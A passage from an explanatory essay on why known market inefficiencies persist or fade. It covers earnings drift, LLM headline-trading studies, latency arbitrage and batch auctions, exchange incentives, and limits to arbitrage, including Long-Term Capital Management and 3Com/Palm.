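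But by then the funds were buying many times more shares. Greenwood and Sammon estimate that the price impact of a given purchase fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, even after allowing for the companies that moved up. They attribute most of this drop to other investors who learned to expect the index funds' purchases and now stand ready to sell to them. Large banks set up teams to do this. Lower trading costs played some part, but they had come down well before the jump disappeared and did not fall by enough to explain the change. There was only weak evidence that traders buy the shares in advance, since new members are still hard to predict.

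After Greenwood and Sammon's data ended in 2020, the jump came back. Sherwood News reported a Goldman Sachs finding that shares joining the S&P 500 since 2021 had beaten the average company in the index by about 4 percentage points on the day of the announcement. *Retail Revival Fuels Comeback of S&P 500 Index Inclusion Effect* (Lawes, 2025) reports that the bank put the gain at 7.4 points for the first part of 2025, and links it to the growth of trading by private individuals since the pandemic. Fewer newcomers were moving up from the MidCap, which by itself would push the average back towards the 5.4% that outsiders gained in the 2010s. Advisor Perspectives (2025) also points to a change in mood. Once people believed the jump was dying, they stopped trading on it, which weakened it further. The mood changed again around 2021, when far more companies began to list their shares for the first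 time.

The second pattern concerns earnings, the profits that companies announce every three months. From 1968 onwards, researchers found that when profits were higher than analysts expected, the share price kept rising for weeks or months after the announcement, when it should have jumped to its new value at once. Anyone could buy after good news and wait for the price to rise further.

To see whether the drift still exists, Martineau studied about 312,000 earnings announcements from 1984 to 2019 that analysts had forecast. He measured each surprise as actual earnings minus the median forecast, divided by the share price. For all but the smallest companies, a surprise of a given size moved the share price six times as much on the announcement day in 2016–2019 as in 1984–1990. For the smallest, known as microcaps, it moved the price three times as much. Surprises have not predicted the following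 60 days' return for larger companies since 2006, or for microcaps since 2016. Leaks that gave investors the news earlier could have produced a similar result, but the drift before announcements weakened too.

The drift disappeared among larger companies almost forty years after it was discovered. Academics wrote about it constantly in that time, so it evidently did not last because traders were unaware of it. It faded over the few years when American exchanges began to quote prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar (2001) and a rule change favoured faster electronic trading (2005).

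Much of the correction now happens without anyone exploiting the mistake. The dealers who keep offers to buy and sell on the exchange are mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose computers react within a fraction of a second. Grégoire and Martineau found that from 2011 to 2015, prices adjusted to earnings news mainly because dealers changed their offers, and much less because others traded with them. A dealer who sees good news withdraws her offer to sell at $40 and posts one at $42, because otherwise she would lose money to a better-informed trader buying at the old price.

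Two studies accepted in 2025 found that the drift still existed. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?*, the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam traced the disagreement largely to microcaps. He repeated one of the tests on American shares from 2001 to 2024. With every company included, the drift had a t-statistic of 2.18, just above the usual threshold of 2 for statistical significance. Without microcaps, it was 1.43. That doesn't prove that the drift is zero, and the difference between the two results is not large. But the drop fits Martineau's finding that the drift lasted longest in microcaps, where k is high.

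### Trading on headlines with a language model

These patterns all faded before language models could analyze the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether such a model could find something that investors had missed. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to classify about 159,000 headlines on American companies, from October 2021 to May 2024, as good or bad for the share price in the short term. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not include the price movements that followed the headlines.

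GPT-4 was very good at predicting how prices would first react to news. A portfolio that followed its reading of overnight news would have made money on 93% of days if it could have traded before the news came out. An ordinary trader has to wait until the market opens, when most of the movement is over. Lopez-Lira and Tang therefore simulated buying at the opening price after good news, selling short after bad news, and closing each position at the end of the day. This earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

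Lopez-Lira and Tang then tracked the strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk that divides the average return by how much returns vary from day to day. Most professional investors would be pleased with a ratio of 1. The headline strategy had 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The researchers think this decline is connected to the rapid spread of language models over the same years. In their theory, the price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how precise those beliefs are. As more traders use a good model, the price moves closer to the model's estimate, leaving less profit for the next person who uses it.

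The trend is suggestive, as Lopez-Lira and Tang say themselves. A Sharpe ratio estimated from a single quarter has a standard error of about 2, and one estimated from five months has an error of about 1.5, so the fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The timing also makes it less clear that traders using the strategy caused the fall. The biggest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came before most people had used a chatbot, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, so nobody could have run this exact strategy for the first half of the period. Investment firms had already started to adopt other language models in 2022, and perhaps they traded on similar readings. But Lopez-Lira and Tang did not observe who was trading, and a change in market conditions could have caused part of the fall.

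Trading costs also explain why the profit existed. The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, so a cost of 0.20% for each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain. For most investors, the mistake was too small to be worth correcting. The profit also depended on the kind of news. GPT-4 read earnings reports correctly, but trading on its reading earned nothing once the market had opened, which agrees with Martineau. After reports that company insiders had bought or sold shares, prices drifted another 0.26% in the direction GPT-4 had indicated.

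Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, try to put a speed on this process. They define the half-life of a trading signal as the time it takes for half of its alpha to disappear:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra decay caused by AI. δ is larger when more firms use AI and their predictions are more similar, and smaller when each trade has more price impact. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI, the signal's half-life is 58 months. If 70% of firms use AI and the similarity of their predictions is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the half-life in the model is 18 months.

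Both half-lives are outputs of the model. Meng and Chen tested it with simulations calibrated to real data, such as the holdings that investment firms report to regulators, but did not directly measure how long a signal now lasts. The results depend heavily on how similar the predictions are, which is hard to observe. If the similarity were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the formula would give a half-life of about 27 months, and if the predictions had nothing in common, AI would not shorten the half-life at all. The baseline is also questionable, because Meng and Chen take the "natural" rate θ from McLean and Pontiff's figures for decay after publication, which already include the effect of competing traders.

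Dehkordi and colleagues measured how much of the overnight news is left to trade on once the market opens. They fixed their analysis before looking at share prices for January to July 2026, and looked at them only once. Several AI models read the overnight news on companies in the S&P 500, with names and dates hidden, and predicted how each share would do. The predictions of three commercial models had a correlation of about 0.075 with the price change between the previous close and the market's opening, which is small but would be useful to anyone who could trade thousands of shares at once. Their correlation with the price change after the opening was about zero.

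Another model, trained by the researchers themselves, had looked promising on data from late 2025, when its correlation with the whole day's price change was 0.065. In the sealed test the correlation fell to 0.020. None of the strategies they had specified in advance made a convincing profit after costs. Arbitrage probably had little to do with the fall in the correlation, because competitors had only a few months to copy an unpublished model. Luck in choosing the model is a more likely cause, as it was in the gap before publication that McLean and Pontiff studied.

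The commercial models were released after the test period, so they might have memorized what happened to the companies. Hiding the names did not prevent this, as the models still picked the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a simple comparison method. Memorization should have made the predictions look better than they were, which makes the zero after the opening more convincing. But the test covered only large companies. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, the drift that followed GPT-4's reading of overnight news was more than five times as strong among the smallest companies as among the rest.

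## Flaws in the rules that competition leaves in place

Premise 2 of the market argument, that using a flaw removes it, is true of pricing mistakes but false of rule flaws, which are defects in a system's rules or design. Using a rule flaw leaves the rules unchanged, as with the sliding robot. If exchanges have rule flaws, competition among traders will not remove them, no matter how many traders know about them.

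In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier uses the word "hacking" broadly for exploiting such flaws. He defines it as finding something that a system allows but that its creators neither intended nor foresaw. A hack "follows the rules of the system but subverts its intent". By this definition, an accountant who finds a loophole in the tax code is a hacker. Because such hackers follow the rules, stricter enforcement will not stop them. Somebody has to change the rules, which Schneier calls patching, a term from software.

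The best-documented case in finance is latency arbitrage, or profiting from public information by reacting to it a fraction of a second before others.

### One race, step by step

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace latency arbitrage to how nearly all big exchanges handle orders. Traders can send an order at any instant, and the exchange's computer processes orders one at a time. Among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first. Exchanges inherited this rule from trading floors, where people could apply it only roughly, but computers apply it even to orders that arrive a millionth of a second apart.

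In an earlier version of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) show one moment when this mattered. The E-mini, a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY, a fund that trades in New York, both track the S&P 500 almost perfectly. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. on 9 August 2011, the E-mini had just jumped by about 2.5 index points. A share of SPY is worth about a tenth of the index, so its price should have risen by about 25 cents, but it had not moved yet.

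Suppose a dealer was offering 1,000 SPY shares at $112.40 when the news from Chicago made them worth $112.65. Her computer sends a message to cancel the old offer and post a higher one, and at the same instant nine other firms send orders to buy her shares at $112.40. All ten firms have seen the same public price, and their equipment is equally fast. But the exchange processes messages one at a time, so the dealer has only a one in ten chance of canceling before a rival's order is filled. Otherwise, one of the rivals buys the shares at $112.40, sells the equivalent amount of the E-mini at its new price, and makes about $250 at her expense, a practice traders call sniping.

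The sniper helps to correct the 25-cent error within milliseconds, but the rule that gave him the chance remains, and the next price jump in Chicago starts another race. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, argues that this violates even the weak form of market efficiency, which covers only past prices, because anyone can see from the last price in Chicago where the price in New York is about to go.

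Dealers recover their losses from ordinary investors by keeping a gap between the price at which they buy and the price at which they sell. Let h be half of that gap, which is what a dealer earns on each share when an investor trades with her. Let J be the amount by which a piece of news changes the share's value. If investors' trades arrive at a rate of a and news arrives at a rate of b, dealers break even in the Budish model when

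a × h = b × (J − h).

The left side is what dealers earn from investors, and the right side is what snipers take from dealers. A dealer's chance of winning the race and escaping is offset by the equal chance of sniping somebody else that she gives up by posting an offer. If J is 10 cents and nine investors trade for every piece of news, h is 1 cent. Between one piece of news and the next, investors pay 9 cents in total, and the winner of the race collects 9 cents.

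In the equation, the prize does not depend on how fast the firms are. If they all halved their reaction times, it would still be 9 cents. Firms keep joining the race or buying faster equipment until their combined spending equals the value of the prize, and investors end up paying for the equipment.

### A prize that does not shrink

From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of a profitable price gap between the E-mini and SPY fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per gap stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Budish and colleagues write that competition "only raised the bar for how fast one has to be". The gaps appeared about a thousand times a day on average, more often when the market was volatile, and were worth around $75 million a year.

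Competing on speed was expensive. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites reports that firms paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

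One pair of investments cannot show how much latency arbitrage there is in a whole market. Ordinary exchange data can't either, because they leave out failed orders, which makes a race look like a normal trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained using its legal powers. The record included the exchange's replies to orders that arrived too late, so the researchers could identify moments when several firms went for the same offer and some of them failed.

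The FTSE 100 companies, the hundred largest on the exchange, averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the next firm was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The gaps were so small that in about 4% of races the exchange processed the winner's message first even though it had arrived slightly after a loser's. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

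The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But the races added up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues scaled this up by trading volume and volatility to roughly $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Because this estimate extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, its order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure.

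The journalist Michael Lewis called the market "rigged", while a lobbyist for fast traders called widespread latency arbitrage a "myth". Latency arbitrage costs about $5 for every $100,000 of shares traded, which a household saving for retirement can ignore. The cost adds up for large investors, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut these investors' trading costs by 17%.

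This is a clear counterexample to premise 2. Thousands of skilled people have known about the flaw for years and use it all day, and it is still there. It is weaker evidence against the conclusion of the market argument, because a newcomer would struggle to make money from the flaw. She would have to match the cables, towers and specialised chips of six established firms. If she were a few millionths of a second slower, she would win very little, however well she understood the market. The exchange can be inexploitable for her, in Yudkowsky's sense, even though one of its rules is plainly defective.

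### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions as a repair. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at once at a single price. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous.

Replacing continuous trading with auctions at fixed intervals makes a small lead in speed nearly worthless. Suppose the fastest firm sees news one millisecond before the slowest. In continuous trading, that millisecond decides every race between them. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, it matters only if the news comes so late in the interval that the fast firm can still act on it and the slow firm cannot, which happens with about one piece of news in 100. In general, a lead of δ in an interval of τ is worth δ/τ of what it is worth in continuous trading.

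Even when the news comes at the last moment, the fast firms have to compete on price. If a dealer is still offering SPY shares at $112.40 when they are worth $112.65, a sniper who bids $112.50 loses to one who bids $112.60, and this competition brings the auction price close to $112.65. The dealer then sells her shares for about what they are worth, so rivalry among traders removes the profit, as it does with an ordinary pricing mistake.

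### The case for fast trading, and a test in Taiwan

Defenders of fast trading say that it makes shares easier to trade and prices more accurate. Electronic trading as a whole has helped. Aquilina and colleagues accept that it lowered the cost of trading, though most of the fall seems to have come before the late 2000s. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that the gap between buying and selling prices is wider than it needs to be, but they do not claim that it is wider than it was in the days of human dealers. The argument about accuracy is weaker when the gain in speed is tiny, because it's hard to see who benefits if the price reflects a profit announcement 5 millionths of a second sooner.

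Defenders can also point to the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which ran batch auctions all day and shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter interval improved the market overall. On 23 March 2020 the exchange replaced the auctions with continuous trading, which it expected to make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020).

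Two studies of the switch disagree about the result. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) matched the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, where the first months of the pandemic were much the same. After the switch, prices moved 36% further against dealers following a trade, a measure of what dealers lose to faster or better-informed traders. Dealers' other costs and profits fell, which offset part of this increase, and investors' trading costs rose by about 5%. Trading costs for less frequently traded shares showed no net change. Prices became more accurate on some measures and less accurate on others.

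Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices more than doubled, from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, and short-term volatility fell by 18% relative to Hong Kong's. Citadel Securities is one of the largest fast-trading firms, so it has an interest in the answer. The 18% figure also depends on the firm's assumption that Taiwan would have shared Hong Kong's 12.5% rise in volatility. Taiwan's own volatility fell by only about 5.5%.

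Trading volume rose in both studies. Citadel Securities counts the rise as a benefit to investors, while Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably caused it, since each successful snipe is a trade. Indriawan and colleagues compare costs more carefully, matching company with company and allowing for differences in volume and volatility. But they count only the shares on offer at the best price, so Citadel Securities may be right that very large orders became easier to fill.

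Neither result shows whether batching would work elsewhere. Taiwan's auctions lasted five seconds, fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggested. Waiting five seconds to learn whether she has traded is a burden for an investor, who would barely notice a wait of a tenth of a second.

### Delaying the racers

A speed bump is a smaller repair, which delays incoming orders by a fraction of a second. IEX, a startup, became a full American stock exchange in 2016 with such a delay on all orders. Its software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of step. According to the court ruling quoted in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), IEX then updates its traders' prices, often before the racing orders have got through the delay.

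Cboe, a larger exchange company, proposed a different version for one of its exchanges, EDGA. It would have delayed only orders that would trade immediately, by up to four milliseconds, so that dealers had time to withdraw or change outdated offers. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, rejected the proposal in its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) because Cboe had not shown that favouring dealers in this way was fair. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* reported opposition from firms that profit from racing, such as Citadel Securities, but also from the investment manager BlackRock and groups representing mutual funds. The delay could hurt ordinary investors too, because a dealer could use it to withdraw an offer that an investor had just tried to accept.

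In September 2025 the SEC also approved a plan by IEX to use its speed bump for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court, arguing that the new exchange would tackle a problem that did not exist. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026. The judges found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The ruling cleared IEX to open the exchange later that year.

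### Who has the power and the motive to patch a market

In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), Schneier predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders, because the people who write software, tax laws and financial rules will be able to search for loopholes before the rules take effect. Until then, he expects a dangerous period in which AI finds loopholes in old rules faster than institutions can close them. He also warns that some loopholes become so entrenched that closing them is politically impossible. Latency arbitrage fits this warning. Economists have described the flaw in detail and proposed a repair, but it remains because the people who could make the repair have little reason to do so.

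The firms that win races want to keep them. Investors would gain from ending them, but each loses too little to campaign about it. The exchanges write the rules, and they profit from the races. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, found that American exchanges charge an average of only a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. Exchanges earn much more by selling speed, in the form of fast data feeds and the right to put a trading firm's computers next to the exchange's own. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that speed brought in between $675 million and $790 million in 2015, and between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion by 2022. An exchange that ended the races would lose much of this revenue.

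Budish, Lee and Shim model why competition between exchanges may not fix this. If one exchange switched to batch auctions, dealers there would no longer fear snipers and could offer better prices. American rules make it easy for investors to go wherever the price is best, so in the model all the trading moves to the new exchange, which can charge a fee for the improvement. But once a rival copies the design, the two undercut each other until the fee is zero, and neither can sell speed any longer. Each exchange would gain by switching alone, but all of them would be worse off if they all switched. Exchanges that expect to compete year after year can therefore all keep the flawed design, because each expects to be copied if it switches.

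The model shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it explains what happened. Exchanges do sometimes experiment. Cboe won approval in 2021 to run batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. No large exchange has replaced continuous trading altogether. Exchanges may have another motive for keeping it, since they earn more when people trade more, and volume in Taiwan rose after the auctions there ended.

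A regulator could order every exchange to switch to batch auctions. The head of the SEC said in 2014 that she was wary of rules that tried to set the best trading speed, but was open to exchanges trying batch auctions themselves. Budish, Lee and Shim think a milder intervention would be enough, such as a period in which nobody may copy the first exchange to switch. Regulators can also ban a particular trick without changing the market's design, as they do with spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders she intends to cancel.

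Exchanges do patch some flaws, as a recent dispute at Eurex, Europe's largest derivatives exchange, shows. Eurex let each connection send at most 30,000 messages a second. Some firms save time by sending the start of an order before the news arrives, then finishing or dropping it once they see the news. Mosaic Finance, a trading firm in Paris, accused its rivals of sending millions of malformed fragments a second, which Eurex's counters did not register as messages. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Mosaic put the advantage at 3.2 billionths of a second, about the time light takes to travel a metre. Mosaic said that when it tried the trick itself over ten sessions in spring 2024, its share of races won in one market rose from 7% to 28%.

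Those figures come from a firm that says the practice cost it a lot of money, and Eurex denied that anyone had broken its rules. In December 2024 a German court ruled that Mosaic had no standing to make the exchange's supervisor step in, because the supervisor acts only in the public interest. Eurex changed the rule anyway, so that from 20 April 2026 its limit was to cover every packet of data, including the fragments. Traders told Global Trading that this shut the practice down (*Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*), while Eurex called it part of its regular improvements. The change came about two years after Mosaic's tests, and it closed a way around the message limit but left the race itself in place.

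## Known pricing mistakes that persist

Premise 3 of the market argument is that nothing stops searchers from fully exploiting a flaw. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and constraints that stop traders from correcting a mistake they know about. The overpriced houses that nobody could sell short were one example, but these limits also exist in some of the world's busiest markets.

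### Other people's money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is the best-known account of these limits. It starts with a trade that is almost free of risk. Suppose a contract to deliver German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London, and an identical contract costs 245,000 marks in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. She doesn't receive the 5,000-mark difference yet. She has to deposit 6,500 marks with the two exchanges, which then charge or pay her as prices move. If both prices go to 242,500, she collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she has to pay 5,000 marks at once. She will still make a profit in the end if she can make that payment.

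Few people who understand such trades are rich enough to fund them alone. Most manage money for banks, endowments and wealthy individuals, who do not follow the details. When the gap widens, these clients see only a loss and cannot tell whether bad luck or incompetence caused it, so it is reasonable for some of them to withdraw their money. A wider gap means a larger profit for anyone who can still hold the trade, but the withdrawals force the manager to sell when she would like to buy. Her selling pushes the price further from its proper value.

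In an example from Shleifer and Vishny, an asset is certain to be worth $1 in the end, but pessimistic investors on their own would price it at 70 cents. Specialist traders have 20 cents to spend per unit of the asset, which lifts the price to 90 cents. Then the pessimists become gloomier, and on their own would price it at 60 cents. The specialists lose about 15% on what they hold, and their clients withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost, which leaves the specialists with only 16.4 cents per unit. The price falls to about 76 cents, compared with 80 cents if they still had their 20 cents. The specialists end up owning less of the asset than they did at 90 cents.

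A manager who expects this will be careful from the start. In the example, the specialists keep some cash in reserve if the chance that the pessimists become gloomier is above 35%. At a 50% chance, this reserve lowers the first price from 90 cents to about 87. Fear of a wider gap therefore leaves more of the mistake uncorrected, even if the gap never widens.

American bank shares fell sharply in 1990 and 1991, and many fund managers who specialized in cheap shares bought heavily. When prices kept falling, clients left and the managers had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of these funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

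One objection is that other traders could step in with their own money. Shleifer and Vishny accept that enough of them would solve the problem, but doubt that enough would come, because most people who understand a particular market have already made the same bet and outsiders lack the experience to replace them. Managers could also forbid clients to withdraw, but such contracts were uncommon in 1997 because clients dislike being stuck with a manager who may be bad. *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, a later paper by Hombert and Thesmar, models managers who choose their funding in advance. It predicts that funds with stable funding will recover more strongly after a bad spell.

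### Being right and going bankrupt

Lenders can do more damage than clients, because they can demand repayment faster. Suppose two government bonds will each pay $100 in a year and nothing before then. One costs $95 and the other, which is newer and more popular, costs $96. A trader with $4 million buys two million of the cheaper bonds and sells short two million of the more expensive ones, borrowing what she needs. The $1 gap must close by the time the bonds pay out, so she is certain to make $2 million if she can keep both positions until then. That would be a 50% return before interest and fees.

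The table shows what happens if the gap widens first, for her and for a more cautious trader who starts with the same $4 million but trades only 500,000 pairs of bonds.

| Time | Gap between the bonds | Money left with 2 million pairs | Money left with 500,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| After 3 months | $1.80 | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |
| After 6 months | $3.00 | nothing | $3.0 million |
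| After 12 months | $0 | nothing | $4.5 million |

After six months the first trader has lost everything, and her lenders close the trade. In practice they would close it earlier, while she could still repay them. She was right about both bonds. The cautious trader makes the same bet and ends the year with a 12.5% profit.

A trader who aims for a return of r from a price gap of g is ruined if the gap widens by g/r. That limit is $2 for a gap of $1 and a target of 50%, but 25 cents for a gap of 10 cents and a target of 40%. Competition makes gaps smaller, so a trader who wants to keep earning the same return has to borrow more, and a smaller shock can then ruin her.

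### The fall of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. John Meriwether, a former bond trader at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. Many of its trades resembled the bond example. For instance, it bought slightly older American government bonds and sold short the newest ones, which were a little more expensive because they were easier to trade. The fund earned more than 40% for its clients in both 1995 and 1996.

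Other firms copied the trades and the gaps shrank. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to its clients because it had too few good opportunities, but it kept most of its positions. It started 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own capital and more than $120 billion of borrowed money, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets could wipe out that capital.

On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Frightened investors moved into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones the fund had sold short. Price gaps widened in many markets at once, and the fund lost 44% of its value that month. In early September, Meriwether asked clients for more money, arguing that the opportunities were now unusually attractive. By the reasoning of the bond example he was probably right, but he could not raise enough. On 23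 September, fourteen banks brought together by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

The fund ran out of money because it had borrowed so much, while rivals with similar trades were also selling. Clients did not cause the collapse, since most could not withdraw quickly. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's remark the year before that withdrawals by lenders may matter at least as much as withdrawals by clients. Some of the fund's losses came from ordinary bets that went wrong, including some on Russia. But the banks gradually sold the positions and by early 2000 had recovered their money with a modest profit, so many of the trades must have been sound.

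### Two shares in one business

One of the fund's losing trades involved Royal Dutch, a Dutch company, and Shell, a British one. In 1907 they agreed to pool their businesses and divide the proceeds 60:40, while keeping separate shares. Royal Dutch's total market value should therefore have been one and a half times Shell's. During the 1980s and early 1990s, Royal Dutch was at times about 35% too cheap by this measure and at other times about 15% too expensive.

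Froot and Dabora (1998) found in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* that the relative price of such a twin company rises when the market where investors mostly trade it rises. They tested several explanations, including voting rights, exchange rates and how each parent company spent its share of the income. Only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the pattern, and they could not explain all of it. Froot and Dabora suggest that local investors' mood may account for some of the rest.

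The ratio was public and easy to calculate, so a lack of investors looking for mispricing cannot explain why the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell share prices lasted. The economists Leonard Rosenthal and Colin Young concluded that trading costs in the 1980s would have used up the profit from betting that the gap would close. There was also no date by which it had to close. Long-Term Capital Management bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch short in 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8% to 10% too expensive. By the time the fund had to close the position, Royal Dutch was about 22% too expensive. Nothing forced the two prices together until 2005, when the two companies merged (Fortune, 2021).

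### A company worth less than its own stake in another

The 3Com and Palm mispricing was much larger, and it had an end date. 3Com sold computer network equipment and owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

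*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) compares the prices of 3Com and Palm shares on Palm's first day of trading. Palm closed at $95.06, so the Palm shares that came with one 3Com share were worth about $145. 3Com also had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities, so its shares should have cost well over $145. They closed at $81.81, which implied that everything 3Com owned apart from Palm was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in all.

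Investors could see the mistake in 3Com's price without a model of risk, so the joint hypothesis problem did not arise. Two articles in the Wall Street Journal and one in the New York Times discussed it the next day, and Lamont and Thaler wrote that "even the dimmest of market participants" could understand it. Yet 3Com remained worth less than its Palm shares for more than two months. Lamont and Thaler found 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, and six of them led to the same mistake.

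To profit from the mistake, an investor had to buy one 3Com share and sell short 1.525 Palm shares, but Palm shares were very hard to borrow. 3Com held 95% of them and could not lend them without risking legal trouble and a large tax bill. Individuals held many of the rest in accounts that brokers rarely lend from, and most of the big institutions had agreed not to lend at first. By the first count, short sellers had sold 19% of the publicly traded shares. The figure was 45% a month later and reached 148% in July. It can exceed 100% because someone who buys from a short seller can lend the same share again. The pricing mistake shrank as short selling put more shares on the market.

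Lamont and Thaler use option prices to estimate the full cost of betting against Palm. On 17 March, Palm shares traded at $55.25, but a trader using options to take the equivalent of a short position until August could do so only at $43.57, about $11.70 less. For the 1.525 Palm shares that went with each 3Com share, the difference came to about $17.80. The pricing mistake was worth $16.26 that day, so a trader who used options to get around the shortage of Palm shares would have made no profit. For a bet that lasted until November, the cost was equivalent to an interest rate of 147% a year.

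The fee for borrowing Palm shares was lower, about 35% a year in July, but a borrower had to find a lender, who could ask for the shares back at any time. Lamont made money in brief moments when the option prices were out of line, though he and Thaler doubt that anyone could have done this on a large scale. In Yudkowsky's terms, the price was badly wrong but nearly inexploitable. The people who could gain from knowing about the mistake were those who already owned Palm shares and could sell them.

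### A gap in the largest market of all

Covered interest parity is a rule linking exchange rates to interest rates. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen today, and one-year interest is 2% in dollars and zero in yen. A trader borrows $100, so she will owe $102. She changes the money into 10,000 yen and deposits it. On the same day, she signs a forward contract, which fixes the rate at which she will change the yen back into dollars in a year. If that rate is 98.04 yen to the dollar, she receives $102 and breaks even. At 97.80, she receives about $102.25 and keeps 25 cents, whatever happens to the exchange rate in the meantime. The parity holds when forward rates are at the break-even level.

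In an efficient market, borrowing dollars should cost the same as borrowing another currency and converting it to dollars under a contract that fixes the exchange rate for repayment. The two costs were almost exactly equal for some years before the financial crisis of 2008, but they have differed since. *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, by Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, found that the gap between the dollar and ten other major currencies averaged 0.24% a year from 2010 to 2016 for three-month contracts. Traders exchange about $3 trillion a day in the market for these contracts. To check whether the gap merely reflected the risk that a bank might default, Du and colleagues repeated the calculation with loans backed by government bonds and with the bonds of a development bank guaranteed by the German government. Profits of 0.1% to 0.2% a year remained after trading costs.

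Du and colleagues attribute this gap to the cost of using a bank's balance sheet. After the crisis, regulators required banks to fund at least 3% of everything they own with their shareholders' money, even if the assets are perfectly safe. If shareholders expect a 10% return on that money, a trade has to earn 3% × 10% = 0.30% a year to be worthwhile for the bank. A gap of 0.24% therefore stays open even though the bank's traders can see it. Shleifer and Vishny's explanation cannot account for this, because the trade can last as little as a week, which leaves hardly any time for a gap to ruin anyone.

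The best evidence is the timing of the gap's jumps. Many European banks report this ratio as it stands on the last day of each quarter. The gap on one-week contracts jumps one week before that day, when those contracts start to fall within the report, and the gap on one-month contracts jumps a month before. Three-month contracts always appear in a report, and their gap shows no such pattern. Since January 2015, when European banks had to start publishing the ratio, the jump in one-week contracts has been 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points larger. It is hard to think of another cause that would follow these dates so closely.

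Hedge funds do not have to obey the 3% rule, but they would have to borrow ten or twenty times their own money to make the trade attractive, and they borrow from the banks. Institutions with plenty of their own cash are better placed to make the trade. By the middle of 2016, the Reserve Bank of Australia held more than half of its foreign assets in yen, and had swapped almost all of them back into other currencies.

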